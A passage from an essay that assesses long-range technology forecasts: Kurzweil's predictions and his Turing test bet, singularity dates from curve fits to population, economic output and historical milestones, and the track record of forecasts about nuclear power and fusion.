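| A $4,000 computer matches the brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 50 times too slow at ordinary precision, 3 times at very low precision | Roughly |
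| Most computing goes to neural networks and genetic algorithms | Neural networks use a very large share, genetic algorithms very little | Half |
| People use machine translation in ordinary conversation | Phones and earphones offer it | Yes |
| Electronic memory has fully replaced spinning disks | Data centres still buy hard disks in large numbers | No |
| Carbon nanotube circuits are common | Nearly all chips are silicon | No |
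| Phone calls routinely include 3D images projected into the eye | Very few do | No |
| A fully convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available | Nobody sells one | No |
| Life expectancy is over 100 | Under 75 worldwide, about 85 in the best countries | No |

Adjusted for inflation, the $4,000 computer in Kurzweil's 1999 prediction would cost about $8,000 in 2026, enough to buy four of the 2025 graphics cards at their original price. If the computing power available at that price doubles every 18 months, such a machine would match his figure in about 2034 at ordinary precision, or about 2028 at the very low precision that some AI programs can use. On that basis, this prediction was nine to fifteen years early.

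Kurzweil did better on software. A reader of Armstrong's review commented in 2020 that speech recognition, live captions and translation had become good enough only in the last few years, and that nobody in 1999 would have predicted this by extending the methods of the time. The reader thought Kurzweil's main error was overestimating how much hardware and biology would change.

Virtual reality was Kurzweil's worst subject. The 2020 review had 34 volunteers, each of whom could grade any statement. Graders agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual presence or touch, and marked all five "false". In 2026 people can buy good headsets, but most don't use them. The main obstacle seems to be weak demand, which faster chips do not fix. Remote teaching had a similar problem. Kurzweil predicted that most exchanges between teachers and students would be remote by 2019. This came true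 temporarily in 2020 because of the pandemic, until schools reopened.

In medicine, the trend he relied on continued without bringing the benefits he expected. Reading a genome became far cheaper, but researchers still have to test drugs on people and wait for the results. In his 1999 book he had high hopes for angiogenesis inhibitors, drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply. An imaginary interviewer from the future tells him in the book that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and Kurzweil replies that he had not been willing to predict that, which Rennie calls "having it both ways".

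Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports a bolder medical forecast that Kurzweil currently holds. He expects "longevity escape velocity" by about 2032, when medicine would add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. Most of the relevant work is still in cells, animals or preliminary human trials. Even if a drug worked perfectly in a 2027 trial, there would be little time before 2032 to measure its effect on how long people live.

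### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). It was the first bet administered by the Long Now Foundation. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies and emotions, and that a machine could not learn the same things from books. Kurzweil expected a machine to get much of its knowledge by reading, which is close to how companies later trained language models.

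The terms, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much stricter than those of the five-minute tests that language models have passed. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per interview, which makes 24 hours of conversation in a single trial. To pass, the computer has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human
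- get a median ranking for humanness at least as high as those of two of the three people

Even a computer that the judges could not tell from the people would often fail the ranking requirement. The judges would be ranking four equal candidates at random, so the computer would come in the top two half the time, and ties would raise its chance of passing only somewhat above that. Each test session has at least three trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many the computer has to pass. A committee could decide this, with one member for each side and a third chosen by those two.

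The timing favours Kurzweil, because one success before the end of 2029 wins the bet. He can call for an early session if he raises the money, though the foundation does not have to hold more than two before the final one in 2029.

Kurzweil has not relied on a technicality to claim success. When the organisers of the 2014 contest announced that a program posing as a Ukrainian teenager had passed the Turing test, he tried it himself and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

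The bet was still open in December 2026. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, asked whether a computer would pass under these rules in time. By October 2025, about 525 people had given a combined forecast of 85%. Their median date for a long, adversarial Turing test under different rules was May 2029, which leaves much less room for delay. Kurzweil could also lose the bet even if a computer were good enough to pass, either through bad luck with the rankings or because no company wants to train a model to pretend to be a person for two hours.

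### From gadgets to the two main dates

The 42% and 24% scores are better evidence of Kurzweil's habits than of his chance of being right about 2029, because whether people wear computers as jewellery has little to do with whether a machine can do the work of a scientist. He tends to expect products too soon, underestimates how long people take to adopt them, and grades himself too kindly. All of these are reasons to push his dates later.

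Anyone who defends Kurzweil's gadget predictions as ten years early should also add ten years to his 2029 date for human-level AI, which moves it to 2039. The 2019 results fit about as well with technology taking twice as long as he expects. In that case, the thirty-year forecast he made in 1999 should come true in 2059.

But by 2026, the abilities of AI systems were much better evidence about his 2029 prediction than his record on gadgets. They could converse fluently and solve research problems in mathematics. By his original standard, a machine that passes the Turing test, he looks likely to be right or only slightly wrong. His newer standard, expertise in thousands of fields, is also close to being met. His explanation of how machines would get there has held up less well than his date, since engineers made most of this progress by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, with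 little help from brain scans.

The 2045 date deserves less confidence. It depends on nanotechnology, medicine, and wearable and implanted devices, the subjects on which his predictions have failed worst. The best argument for it is that human-level AI in 2029 would leave 16 years for machines to do the research, so those fields might progress far faster than in the past. Machines could design a brain implant quickly, but surgeons would still have to test it on volunteers for years, and millions of healthy people would have to want one.

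## 2001 to 2020: physicists fit curves to economic and evolutionary history

In the early 2000s, several physicists returned to Heinz von Foerster's method of fitting a curve to the distant past and reading a date off it. They applied it to economic output, share prices and the whole history of life as well as to population. Their dates were decades apart, and most of the physicists expected a change of direction around the date rather than an explosion. One of them, Theodore Modis, thinks the singularity cannot happen, though Ray Kurzweil took the data for one of his best-known charts from him.

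### Population, output and share prices

By 2001 world population growth had been slowing for thirty years, but two physicists at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought a singularity still lay ahead. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) used 18 United Nations estimates of population from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output over the same period, and six share indices, including the Dow Jones index of American shares, extended back to 1790. They found that population, output and all six indices had grown faster than exponentially.

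The date was harder to estimate, because a later date with a steeper curve looks much like an earlier date with a shallower one. Curves with the date fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all fit the population figures tolerably well, and curves fixed at 2040, 2050 or 2060 all fit world output. When the date was not fixed in advance, the simplest fits gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P, another American share index.

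Their headline date, 2052 ± 10, comes from a more elaborate formula. Sornette had studied how materials crack and how markets crash, and in both cases he had found waves that come faster and faster as the break approaches. He and Johansen added waves of this kind to the population curve:

p(t) = A + B(T − t)^z + C(T − t)^z cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ)

T is the date of the singularity. With their value of ω, each wave is about 2.7 times as long as the next. The typical error fell from about 110 million people to 30 million. Some improvement was inevitable, because the new formula fits fewer than twenty data points with seven adjustable constants instead of four. The best fit gave 2056, and a second solution gave 2079.

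To see how firm the date was, they dropped a few points from one end of the data or the other. Dropping the oldest figures made little difference. Dropping the newest ones mattered much more:

| Last population figure used | Date of the singularity | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

They set the 1970 result aside as an outlier, and 2052 ± 10 covers the rest. The "± 10" therefore describes how far the answer moved when they removed a few data points, not a probability. The last column is more worrying, because adding thirty years of data moved the predicted date 28 years later, so the singularity seemed about as far off in 1999 as in 1970. We should expect this if someone keeps refitting an accelerating curve to growth that has stopped accelerating.

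Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and they did not expect anything to become infinite. In theory, a coin spinning on a table would wobble faster and faster until its speed became infinite, but friction stops it first. They argued that people would likewise enter a "new regime" some decades before the mathematical date, and that the slowdown showed this had begun. The possibilities they suggested included a severe recession, a balance with nature and the colonisation of other planets. This reading is sensible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, since they counted both faster growth before 1970 and slower growth after it as evidence for the same singularity.

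They made one forecast that we can check. Their best fit put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, although they advised taking the later part of the curve with a "hand-full of salt". The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600. It passed 36,000 in late 2021 and 40,000 in 2024, and it began 2026 at about 48,000, less than half the forecast for that year. The share data also did not determine a single date for the singularity. Five versions of the fit met their conditions, with singularities in 2007, 2009, 2046, 2053 and 2067, and the errors of the 2046 and 2053 versions differed by less than one part in ten thousand.

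### Turning a list of events into a curve

There is no official measure of how fast the world changes, so Modis made his own from lists of turning points. He collected the lists from thirteen sources, including an encyclopedia, a museum timeline and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He merged events that fell close together and was left with 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov independently drew up a list of 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc.

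The social scientist Andrey Korotayev later analysed both lists. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used a step that he credits to Panov, which is to divide one by the number of years until the next milestone. If the next milestone comes after 125 years, the rate of change is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. He then looked for the curve that best fitted the rates. For Modis's list, without the Big Bang, it was

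y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones a year and t is the date. This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.999. Kurzweil had called the same data exponential, and Korotayev points out that they are not.

Turned upside down, the formula gives the number of years from each milestone to the next:

| Milestone on Modis's list | Date | Actual years to the next | Years by the formula |
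|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing | 1461 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 1900 | 50 | 63 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, the transistor | 1950 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | | 17 |

Panov's list gave almost the same curve, with a singularity in 2027. Korotayev was struck by this because the two men had shared no sources and many of their milestones differed. He was also struck by how close both dates were to von Foerster's 2026.

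But Panov had already calculated a date of 2004 from his own list by another method. He estimated that each phase of history was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and added up the remaining phases. Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, made a similar calculation in 2001 and got 1981. So the 2027 date depends on how Korotayev fitted the curve as well as on what happened in history.

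### Events 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago

A small example shows why such lists nearly always accelerate. Suppose someone picks three memorable events, which happened 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 900 years and 90 years, so the rates are 1/900 and 1/90. The hyperbola

y = 1.11/(now − t)

passes exactly through both rates and becomes infinite today. It makes no difference what the events were or what caused them. Somebody who had chosen events in the same way in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

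Korotayev's formula has the same structure. The constant 2.054 means that each milestone on Modis's list is on average about half as far from 2029 as the one before it. Anyone who lists one or two big events from the last few decades, a few from the last few centuries and a few from the last few millennia will get a similar pattern.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made such a list with the halving built in. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he placed the main chapters of human history at 512 lifetimes of 80 years before a final date, then at 256, 128 and so on, and found that they converged around 2040. He allowed each date an error of about 10%. For agriculture, at 128 lifetimes, this gives a window of 2,000 years, and it is easy to find an important event in a period that long.

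Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, raises this objection against his own work. He recalls being told that he should have counted Facebook as a milestone, and wondering whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of it. People remember more of the recent past, and this alone might explain the whole pattern. He answers that a few events of the highest importance would still be remembered. He adds that his results depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too well documented for historians to have missed anything so big. The second point is reasonable, but six milestones are few data points for fitting a curve.

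Part of the problem is that people notice differences in proportion to the size of what they are comparing, which psychologists call the Weber–Fechner law. Ten years seems long when we think about the last century and trivial when we think about the Stone Age. In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) accepts that this effect alone can produce a hyperbola, but argues that real acceleration is the main explanation for these two lists.

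His argument from independent lists is weaker than it looks, because Modis and Panov could share a bias without sharing a source. They read different books, but they and nearly all the authors they read were looking back from the twentieth century. Population estimates are better evidence because they don't depend on which events people find memorable. Korotayev cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that the population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between successive milestones, about the same factor by which the gaps between them shrank. This supports a real link between population and invention in human history, but it can't explain the milestones before there were people, and population stopped following the pattern in the 1970s.

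A chapter on evolutionary trees in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) argues that if an acceleration is real, its end date should stay the same whether researchers count only the greatest events or include lesser ones. Modis's later work passes this partial test, since he got almost the same forecasts from all 128 of the events he had collected as from the 56 that appeared more than once. But older events, great and small alike, are more likely to have been forgotten, so a biased list could pass too.

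### Modis's S-curve

Modis accepts that history has accelerated but thinks it follows an S-curve, like the growth of a fruit fly population in a milk bottle. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he points out that such a curve looks exponential at first. When it reaches 13% of its ceiling, an exponential curve is only 15% above it, so people can easily mistake one for the other. Growth is fastest at the halfway point, then slows.

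He applied this to several trends that Kurzweil relied on, and his forecasts did badly:

| Modis's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Internet use had peaked at 72% of people in the US and would not rise much above 67% in the EU | It passed 90% in both |
| Elsewhere it would reach a ceiling of 33% in ten years | It was about 60% by 2022 |
| The number of transistors on a processor would grow less than eightfold, from two or three billion | Apple sold a laptop chip with 57 billion in 2021 |
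| The growth of US output would progressively slow from 2013 | It averaged about 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, up from 1.8% in the previous twelve years |

Modis did say that Internet use in poorer countries would eventually rise much further. He was also right that no physical quantity grows exponentially for ever, but he wrongly thought the ceilings were close. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a forecaster cannot tell from early data where the ceiling is, and small errors in those data can change the estimated ceiling a lot.

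Modis also used his milestones to test the two views against each other. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap therefore means more added complexity. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he extended an exponential and an S-curve through these values to forecast dates. The table also includes the dates implied by Korotayev's hyperbola.

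| Curve | Milestones due after 1995 |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2027 and infinitely many more by 2029 |
| S-curve | 2033, 2078, 2146 |

Modis reported that none of the five exponential milestones had appeared. There had been many small advances, but none comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He thought the milestone of 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields. He also mentioned the gloomier possibility of "Humans disappear", the second of two future milestones on Boyer's list.

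Modis then changed his count in a 2025 paper, treating the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone as important as the Internet. This made the gap after 1995 28 years. The S-curve had given 38 years, the hyperbola 17 and the exponential 14. The S-curve was closest, but AI came ten years before its date, an unfavorable result for a theory of slowing change.

These scores depend on who decides what counts as a milestone. An enthusiast who knows which years the hyperbola predicts could choose the image-recognition program AlexNet for 2012 and the language model GPT-3 for 2020, and the hyperbola would appear to fit. A fair test requires defining the next milestone before it happens, which neither Modis nor Korotayev did precisely enough.

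Modis still fits an S-curve but has changed its dates. He now uses 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and expects the next one in 2050–2052. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) suggests that this milestone will be a cluster of advances in fields such as bioengineering and nanotechnology, and will add less complexity than AI did. Modis notes that population growth peaked about 25 years before his complexity curve did, roughly the time a baby takes to become a productive adult.

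By his own dates, however, the last three gaps were 46, 46 and 28 years. Earlier gaps had shrunk by an average factor of about 2.5 from one to the next, so the acceleration may well have weakened. But the most recent gap is still the shortest on the list, so the decline he forecasts has not started. Even if he is right and the next milestone arrives around 2050, that gap will be about as long as the last one, which would show a plateau and not yet a decline.

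### A singularity in 2106

Korotayev also co-wrote a forecast with a much later date. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2022), an expanded version of a 2020 journal article, covers only technology, not biology, over the past 40,000 years. It divides this period into four eras: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, industry, and a "cybernetic" era that began in the 1950s. Each era has six phases. A hyperbola fitted to the rate at which the phases follow one another (R² = 0.99) reaches infinity in the early 22nd century.

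To date phases that have not happened yet, they assume that the six phases of every era take up roughly the same shares of its length. They then calculate the later phases of the cybernetic era from the length of its first, which ran from the 1950s to the mid-1990s. The future part of the curve therefore comes from the theory, so the close fit does not confirm the theory. The era lengths don't look very regular either. In Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, a 2020 interview, Korotayev gives them as 30,000, 9,400 and 525 years, with 135 to 160 for the current one. The second era was about a third as long as the first, and the third was about one-eighteenth as long as the second.

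In the interview he puts the singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years, and says an earlier one already occurred in 2018. By this he means a point where acceleration turns into slowdown. He expects a new burst of progress from about 2030, led by medicine because the world's population is ageing, and then a long decline.

The forecast for 2106 will not be settled for a long time, but one of his supporting claims has already held up poorly. He told the interviewer that experts expected breakthroughs in only two or three of twelve fields of AI and slower growth in the others. Within six years, AI systems could converse fluently and solve research problems in mathematics.

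### Two models of economic growth

Economic output is a better measure than milestones because nobody has to decide which events were important. But the figures before about 1800 are rough guesses, which economists often derive from population, so they are not fully independent evidence of hyperbolic growth.

Robin Hanson, who trained in physics before he became an economist, divided the economic record into periods of exponential growth. Johansen and Sornette, who got their output data from him, report that he needed three: hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew more than a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before. In Hanson's model, the growth rate is constant within a period and occasionally jumps to a new level, so there is no finite-time singularity.

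Another jump of the same size would take the world economy from doubling about every twenty years to doubling in less than three months. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson wrote that his results "weakly" suggested such a jump within the next century. The caution is warranted, because there are only two past jumps to learn from. Hanson noticed that output had grown by a factor of a few hundred in each period. It has grown about a hundredfold since 1820, so if "a few hundred" means 200 to 400, one or two doublings remain. At 3% a year, that puts the jump between the 2040s and the 2060s. Starting the industrial period in 1700 instead removes about one doubling, which makes the jump 23 years earlier.

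In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, who studied mathematics and worked for Open Philanthropy, modeled world economic growth as a single process. As in von Foerster's equation, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, but Roodman added random shocks, so the same economy could grow faster or slower by chance. He fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Because of the shocks, it gives a range of dates when output becomes infinite, and the middle of the range is 2047.

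That range reflects random variation within the model but not the chance that the model is wrong, and there is some sign that it is. On a hyperbola, the time left until infinity equals a constant, k, divided by the growth rate, and in Roodman's fit k is about 1.8. For output to become infinite in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing by nearly 7% a year in 2020. It was growing by about 3% a year before the pandemic, which would put infinity around 2080. The median date of 2047 therefore depends on half a century of disappointing growth being bad luck that will soon end. Roodman noticed that recent growth was slower than his model implied. He took the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run, and showed that the same kind of model can end in collapse if production uses up natural resources.

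| | Hanson | Roodman |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of growth | Steady periods with sudden jumps | Continuous acceleration with random shocks |
| Does output become infinite? | No | Yes, in the formula |
| Date | Within about a century of 2000 | 2047 as a median |
| Main weakness | Only two earlier jumps | Growth since the 1970s has been too slow |

If Roodman's model is right, growth should already be rising gradually. Under Hanson's model, decades of steady 3% growth are not evidence against another sudden jump, because the economy also grew steadily before the earlier ones.

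Population growth has slowed, so any new acceleration needs another source. Johansen and Sornette worked out one possibility, in which the number of people stays fixed but knowledge and capital feed each other. Better technology raises output, people invest some of the output in research equipment, and the equipment speeds up research:

dA/dt = bA^θ K^β

A is knowledge and K is capital. The exponent θ measures how much existing knowledge helps research, and β measures how much equipment does. Knowledge alone gives a singularity only if θ is above 1. When output is also invested in capital, a sum θ + β above 1 is enough, for example if each exponent is 0.6. A singularity is therefore mathematically possible without population growth. We can't determine from historical totals of population and output whether research works this way, and predicting a date would require good measurements of both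 exponents.

### What an R² of 0.999 is worth

R² compares a curve's errors with the spread of the data, and Modis's gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion years. Korotayev's formula typically misses a gap by about 20%, which is tiny compared with that spread, so R² comes out at 0.999.

The choice of singularity date hardly affects the fit. If we repeat the calculation from Modis's dates with the singularity in 2045 instead of 2029, R² is the same to three decimal places, and any date from 2000 to 2100 gives at least 0.998. A shift of 16 years is negligible compared with the time since the dinosaurs, so in practice the last few gaps between events determine the date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) makes the same criticism more generally, concluding that statistical error makes a reliable singularity date almost impossible to estimate. It adds that the infinity disappears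 when growth happens in separate steps, as it does in most real systems.

A close fit also does not show which curve is right, because curves that fit billions of years of history about equally well give very different forecasts for the next thirty years. Modis found that the exponential and the S-curve described his milestones about equally well, except at the most recent point. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* similarly notes that his data could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity.

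Korotayev's hyperbola becomes infinite in 2029, so the milestones must depart from it before then. They could do so by slowing down, as population growth did, or by speeding up until they hit some physical limit. In 2018 Korotayev argued for a slowdown and saw no reason to expect technology to accelerate enormously around 2029. The equation was the same seven years later, but AI had advanced, and Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one.

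## How dates for nuclear power, fusion and other technologies turned out

The physicists who fitted curves to world history were working outside their subject, so their results are weak evidence of how well physicists predict physics. Nuclear energy is a fairer test, because physicists discovered it, built the first reactors and made most of the early forecasts.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the first reactor

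On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to doubt it. The year before, physicists in his Cambridge laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other. As a result, the equipment used much more energy than the splits released.

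Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the next day's newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing a road when he thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and those four could release eight, without anyone having to keep firing particles at it.

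Szilard patented this chain reaction without knowing which element would work. He tried several without success, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that there was no point in keeping it. That same week, chemists in Berlin reported the experiment that revealed that uranium atoms could be split. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago, which included Szilard, started the first reactor.

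Rutherford gave no date or probability, so his forecast can't be scored properly. He is still right if he meant only that firing protons at nuclei would never be a source of power. But if he meant that no method would ever get power from nuclei, he was wrong within about nine years.

Szilard recalled that in early 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, said ten per cent. Fermi produced one himself less than four years later, which gives his forecast a Brier score of 0.81. One forecast proves little, but Fermi was the leading expert on neutrons and perhaps as well placed as anyone to judge.

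Physicists and engineers were too optimistic about the next kind of reactor, the fast breeder, which produces more fuel than it uses. According to Modern Power Systems, a leading nuclear spokesman of the 1950s said that new technologies took about twenty years to reach practical use, and that the breeder would too. Only a handful of breeders were running in 2026.

### Bhabha's twenty years

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as happens in the Sun. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot, and a reactor has to hold it in place without letting it touch the walls.

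In August 1955 Homi Bhabha, a physicist who ran India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. He was giving the opening address as president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He admitted that the technical problems were formidable, but argued that no known law of nature ruled out controlled fusion and pointed out that fewer than fifteen years had passed since Fermi's first reactor.

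That argument is weak because it relies on one precedent, and an unusually easy one. Fermi's reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium that worked at room temperature. According to Time's *The Atomic Future*, some scientists at the conference thought Bhabha highly optimistic, but he insisted that he was being conservative. Modern Power Systems reports that when a journalist at the next conference, in 1958, asked how long fusion would take now, he answered "Twenty minus two". This moved his date by only a year, to 1976.

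Whether he was right depends partly on who reported his prediction. According to Time, he said fusion would provide useful electric power by 1975, which was wrong. Scientific American reported in October 1955 that he said it would be possible to "derive energy" from fusion. The IAEA, the UN's atomic energy agency, later quoted him as predicting only that someone would discover a method of releasing fusion energy, and judged this true "in some sense". Within twenty years, physicists had used tokamaks, ring-shaped magnetic chambers, to hold fuel at about 12 million degrees, and the fuel gave off neutrons as fusion should. The IAEA's judgement is generous, because the tokamaks used far more energy than they released. The same was true of the 1932 experiments in Rutherford's laboratory, which people don't count as achieving atomic power.

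Bhabha's optimism was common at the time. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a RAND Corporation experiment with what it called the Delphi technique. The researchers sent experts four rounds of questionnaires, about two months apart, to avoid a face-to-face debate in which a forceful speaker could sway the rest. After each round they told the experts what the others had answered and asked them to reconsider. Of about 150 people approached, 82 took part, divided among six subjects. From the answers, the researchers worked out the year by which each expert thought controlled fusion power had an even chance of arriving. The median was 1986, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1980 to 2000.

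Three-quarters of that panel therefore expected at least an even chance of fusion power by 2000, but it had not arrived by then. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. This result, which physicists call ignition, came 47 years after Bhabha's deadline. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times as much as the capsule released. By 2025 the laboratory had raised its record to 8.6 megajoules, still about 3% of the electricity used.

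No fusion plant was supplying electricity in December 2026. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is due to begin running on full fusion fuel in 2039 and will not generate electricity. Private companies have promised fusion power much sooner. In 2023 the start-up Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028.

### Timetables with a budget attached

Fusion researchers often reply that they never promised a date without conditions. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency published a plan with several timetables, each for a different level of spending.

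| Level of effort | First demonstration power plant |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Spending held at about the level of the time | Never |

Congress passed a law in 1980 that set a goal of a demonstration plant around the turn of the century but did not provide the money. Spending soon fell below the lowest funding level in the plan. Because the funding condition was not met, a strict scorer would have to declare the first four dates void, as with von Foerster's doomsday. The plan's last forecast, which people rarely quote, has been right so far.

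A forecaster can still be held to account for a condition by saying how likely it is. Suppose a physicist in 1976 gave fusion power an 80% chance by 2005 with generous funding and a 5% chance without it, and thought the funding had a 20% chance of materialising. The overall probability is then

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

If the plant is not built in time, the 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04, but someone who remembers only the 80% would score the same physicist at 0.64. A reader who wants to know when fusion will arrive needs the 20%, while a politician deciding on a budget needs the 80% and the chance of funding. The fusion plan included no estimate of its chance of being funded.

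RAND's space specialists ran into the same problem. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the specialists agreed remarkably closely on dates for the next 15 years, and put this down to the space programme's firm timetable. The specialists expected a permanent Moon base by 1984. They had all relied on this timetable, so their forecasts failed when the US government cut funding after the Apollo landings.

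Lack of money does not explain all of fusion's delays. The National Ignition Facility got the roughly $3.5 billion it cost and opened in 2009 with a plan to reach ignition by 2012, but did not reach it until 2022. When ITER's members agreed to build it, they expected to switch it on in 2016, and the date is now 2034. These delays suggest that even the 1976 timetables that assumed generous funding were too short, although by how much is unknown. The people who drew up those timetables were also asking for the money, which is a reason to be wary of their dates.

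### Scoring whole lists

People can easily choose stories like these to suit an argument, citing Rutherford to show that experts are timid or Bhabha to show that they are reckless. A better approach is to take a long list of old forecasts and score all of them.

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a military strategist trained as a physicist. They named 100 innovations that were "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of eight technologists and futurists rate them. The judges worked independently and used a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). A forecast passed if its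 average rating was "Okay" or better.

About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges rated highly the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. They gave their worst ratings to the forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but points out that they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. They must have considered the items on the main list likelier than that. If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their average Brier score was about 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

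Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or fewer in every other field. Computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, while hibernation showed no such trend. Albright suggests that forecasters did better on computers because they could extend the existing trend.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found a similar gap in a very different set of forecasts. They collected 81 statements about the technology of land warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements they knew enough about. A forecast counted as true if anyone in the world had tested a complete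 working system, put one on sale, or begun using one, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit.

| Subject of the forecast | Average score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Sensors and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
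| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

The average was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for the three information subjects and 0.65 for the four physical ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck. The odds of it arising by chance are about 1 in 230 if Kott and Perconti counted half-right forecasts as right, and about 1 in 29 if they counted them as wrong.

The overall figure of 0.76 is less impressive than it looks. A large weapons programme often takes twenty years from concept to first use, so a well-informed author in the 1990s could describe the weapons of 2020 by finding out what laboratories were already working on. The list also includes one forecast that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no such guns would be available on land or in the air. One of the two was very likely to be right, because both could be wrong only if such guns appeared on some other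 vehicle or aircraft. Kott and Perconti also did not count the military technologies that arrived by 2020 but were missing from the forecasts, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study.

### What counts as a hit

Other reviews of technology forecasts give much lower scores. In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that only 14% of forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded. Most of the gap between that figure and Kott and Perconti's 76% probably comes from different scoring rules, though Kott and Perconti present theirs as a much better result.

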